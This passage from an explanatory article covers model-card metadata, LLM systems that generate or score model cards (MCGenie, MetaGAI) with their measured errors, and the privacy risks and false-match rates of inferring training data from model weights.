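| Output 31 | Peacock | Tested | Highest score for 88 of 100 peacocks and 4 of 100 similar birds | Recognises 80–93% of peacocks | 3 Oct 2026 |
| Other training classes | 36 bird species, in a separate list | Inferred | Single-layer metanetwork, corrected for how common each class is | 0.70–0.92 per class | 2 Oct 2026 |
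| Remaining 13 classes | Unknown | None | No candidate reached 0.70 | None | 2 Oct 2026 |
| Accuracy in intended use | Unknown | None | No suitable test set | None | 3 Oct 2026 |
| Licence | Unknown | None | No declaration found; the ancestor's conditions may apply | None | 1 Oct 2026 |

Confidence in an inherited entry depends on how likely it is that the ancestor was identified correctly and that its card is accurate. If the identification is correct with probability 0.98 and the card is right about the training data with probability 0.95, the inherited entry has a confidence of 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93.

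Standard field names would let programs search and compare these cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined documentation for five leading models and 100 Hugging Face cards and found 947 different section names, 97 of them for usage information. It proposes a core of 20 to 30 fields in JSON, a text format that programs can easily read.

Chae and colleagues recommend cryptographic signatures for model cards and metadata that stays with a model when people fine-tune and republish it. The status labels should stay with the metadata. Otherwise, somebody might use inferred classes as training labels for another metanetwork, which would learn the first one's mistakes.

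### Writing cards from papers and code

Other systems write model cards from existing text. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) presents MCGenie, which gives a language model a standard template, the files in a repository and any associated paper. MCGenie is supposed to write "Insufficient information" when the files don't support an entry.

Toma and colleagues tested card generation on 48 popular models with long, detailed cards. The generated cards had an average similarity of 0.9 to reorganised versions of the originals, on a scale where 1 means nearly identical in meaning. But this measure is not very sensitive to missing facts. When they removed the papers from the input files, the new cards still had a median similarity of 0.91 to the ones generated with all the files, even though many more sections were blank.

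To check facts, Toma and colleagues had two language models compare each card section with the files it cited and used a third to settle disagreements. The language models found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards and one to three incorrect sections in each of the others. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23% were unsupported guesses, and 17% involved citations that the language models couldn't verify or that pointed to conflicting sources. The researchers didn't confirm the errors by hand.

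This procedure tests whether the files support a statement, but the files can be wrong or outdated. For OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper large-v3, the generated card listed 80 frequency channels, citing the paper, while the configuration file lists 128. Checking the weights could show which number is correct, because the shape of the network's first layer includes the number of channels.

In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 2,541 sets of documents, each with a paper, a GitHub repository and a Hugging Face page about the same model or dataset. Language models wrote the reference cards from all three sources, and two people and three language models rated a sample of 100. The systems under test received only the paper. They were scored on completeness (the share of the reference card's fields they filled) and on qualities such as faithfulness to the source,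 which language models rated from 1 to 5.

On model cards, the best system, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 4.50 for faithfulness and filled 78.6% of the fields. GPT-5-Mini scored 4.32 but filled only 21.6%. Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness and completeness, although Qwen led on both. Qwen also selected the source passages for the reference cards, which may have raised its completeness score. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for a person to review.

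Mamirov and colleagues' system scores existing documentation instead of writing model cards. It searches the web for each required item, and three language models vote on whether the information is detailed, superficial or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. The scores measure completeness, so a detailed but false statement can raise them.

These systems can save a lot of work when the facts are scattered across papers and code, but they can't recover a fact that nobody wrote down. MCGenie's generated cards had no entry for training datasets in 17 cases, compared with 3 of the 48 original cards. For at least 14 models, MCGenie therefore left out training data that the original card had described. When MCGenie wasn't given the paper, it left the entry blank for 17 of the 26 models that had a paper.

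The models in both tests were also much better documented than a typical lost model. Toma and colleagues chose only cards with at least 1,000 words, and Zhang and colleagues required a paper, code and a model or dataset page.

### Privacy

Reading weights can recover unpublished information, including details the publisher chose to withhold. Shin and colleagues acknowledge this in their ethics statement, but they see their method mainly as a way to make undocumented public models more transparent. They also point out that it recovers only coarse attributes, such as training classes, within a known tree.

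The privacy risk is small for CIFAR100 classes, but even a coarse attribute can be sensitive. If an adapter was trained on pictures of one person, naming its subject may identify that person. A class named after a rare disease could reveal that a hospital had supplied patient scans, even if nobody could recover the scans.

A publisher may have withheld the training data to honour a contract or protect patients, or to hide the use of pictures taken without permission. An investigator can't tell which from the weights. Disclosure could harm the people in the data in some of these cases and help them in others, for example by letting someone discover an unauthorised adapter trained on their face. It therefore makes sense to decide what to publish separately from what to infer. A public card could state that an adapter depicts a real person, while the investigator gives the name only to that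 person or to the site's moderators.

False identifications can also cause harm. Suppose 1% of the adapters on a site depict a particular person, and a method correctly classifies 90% of the adapters that depict that person and 90% of those that don't. About 11 of every 12 adapters it links to the person will be false matches. Before acting on a match, a moderator should run the adapter and compare the images it generates with photographs of the person.
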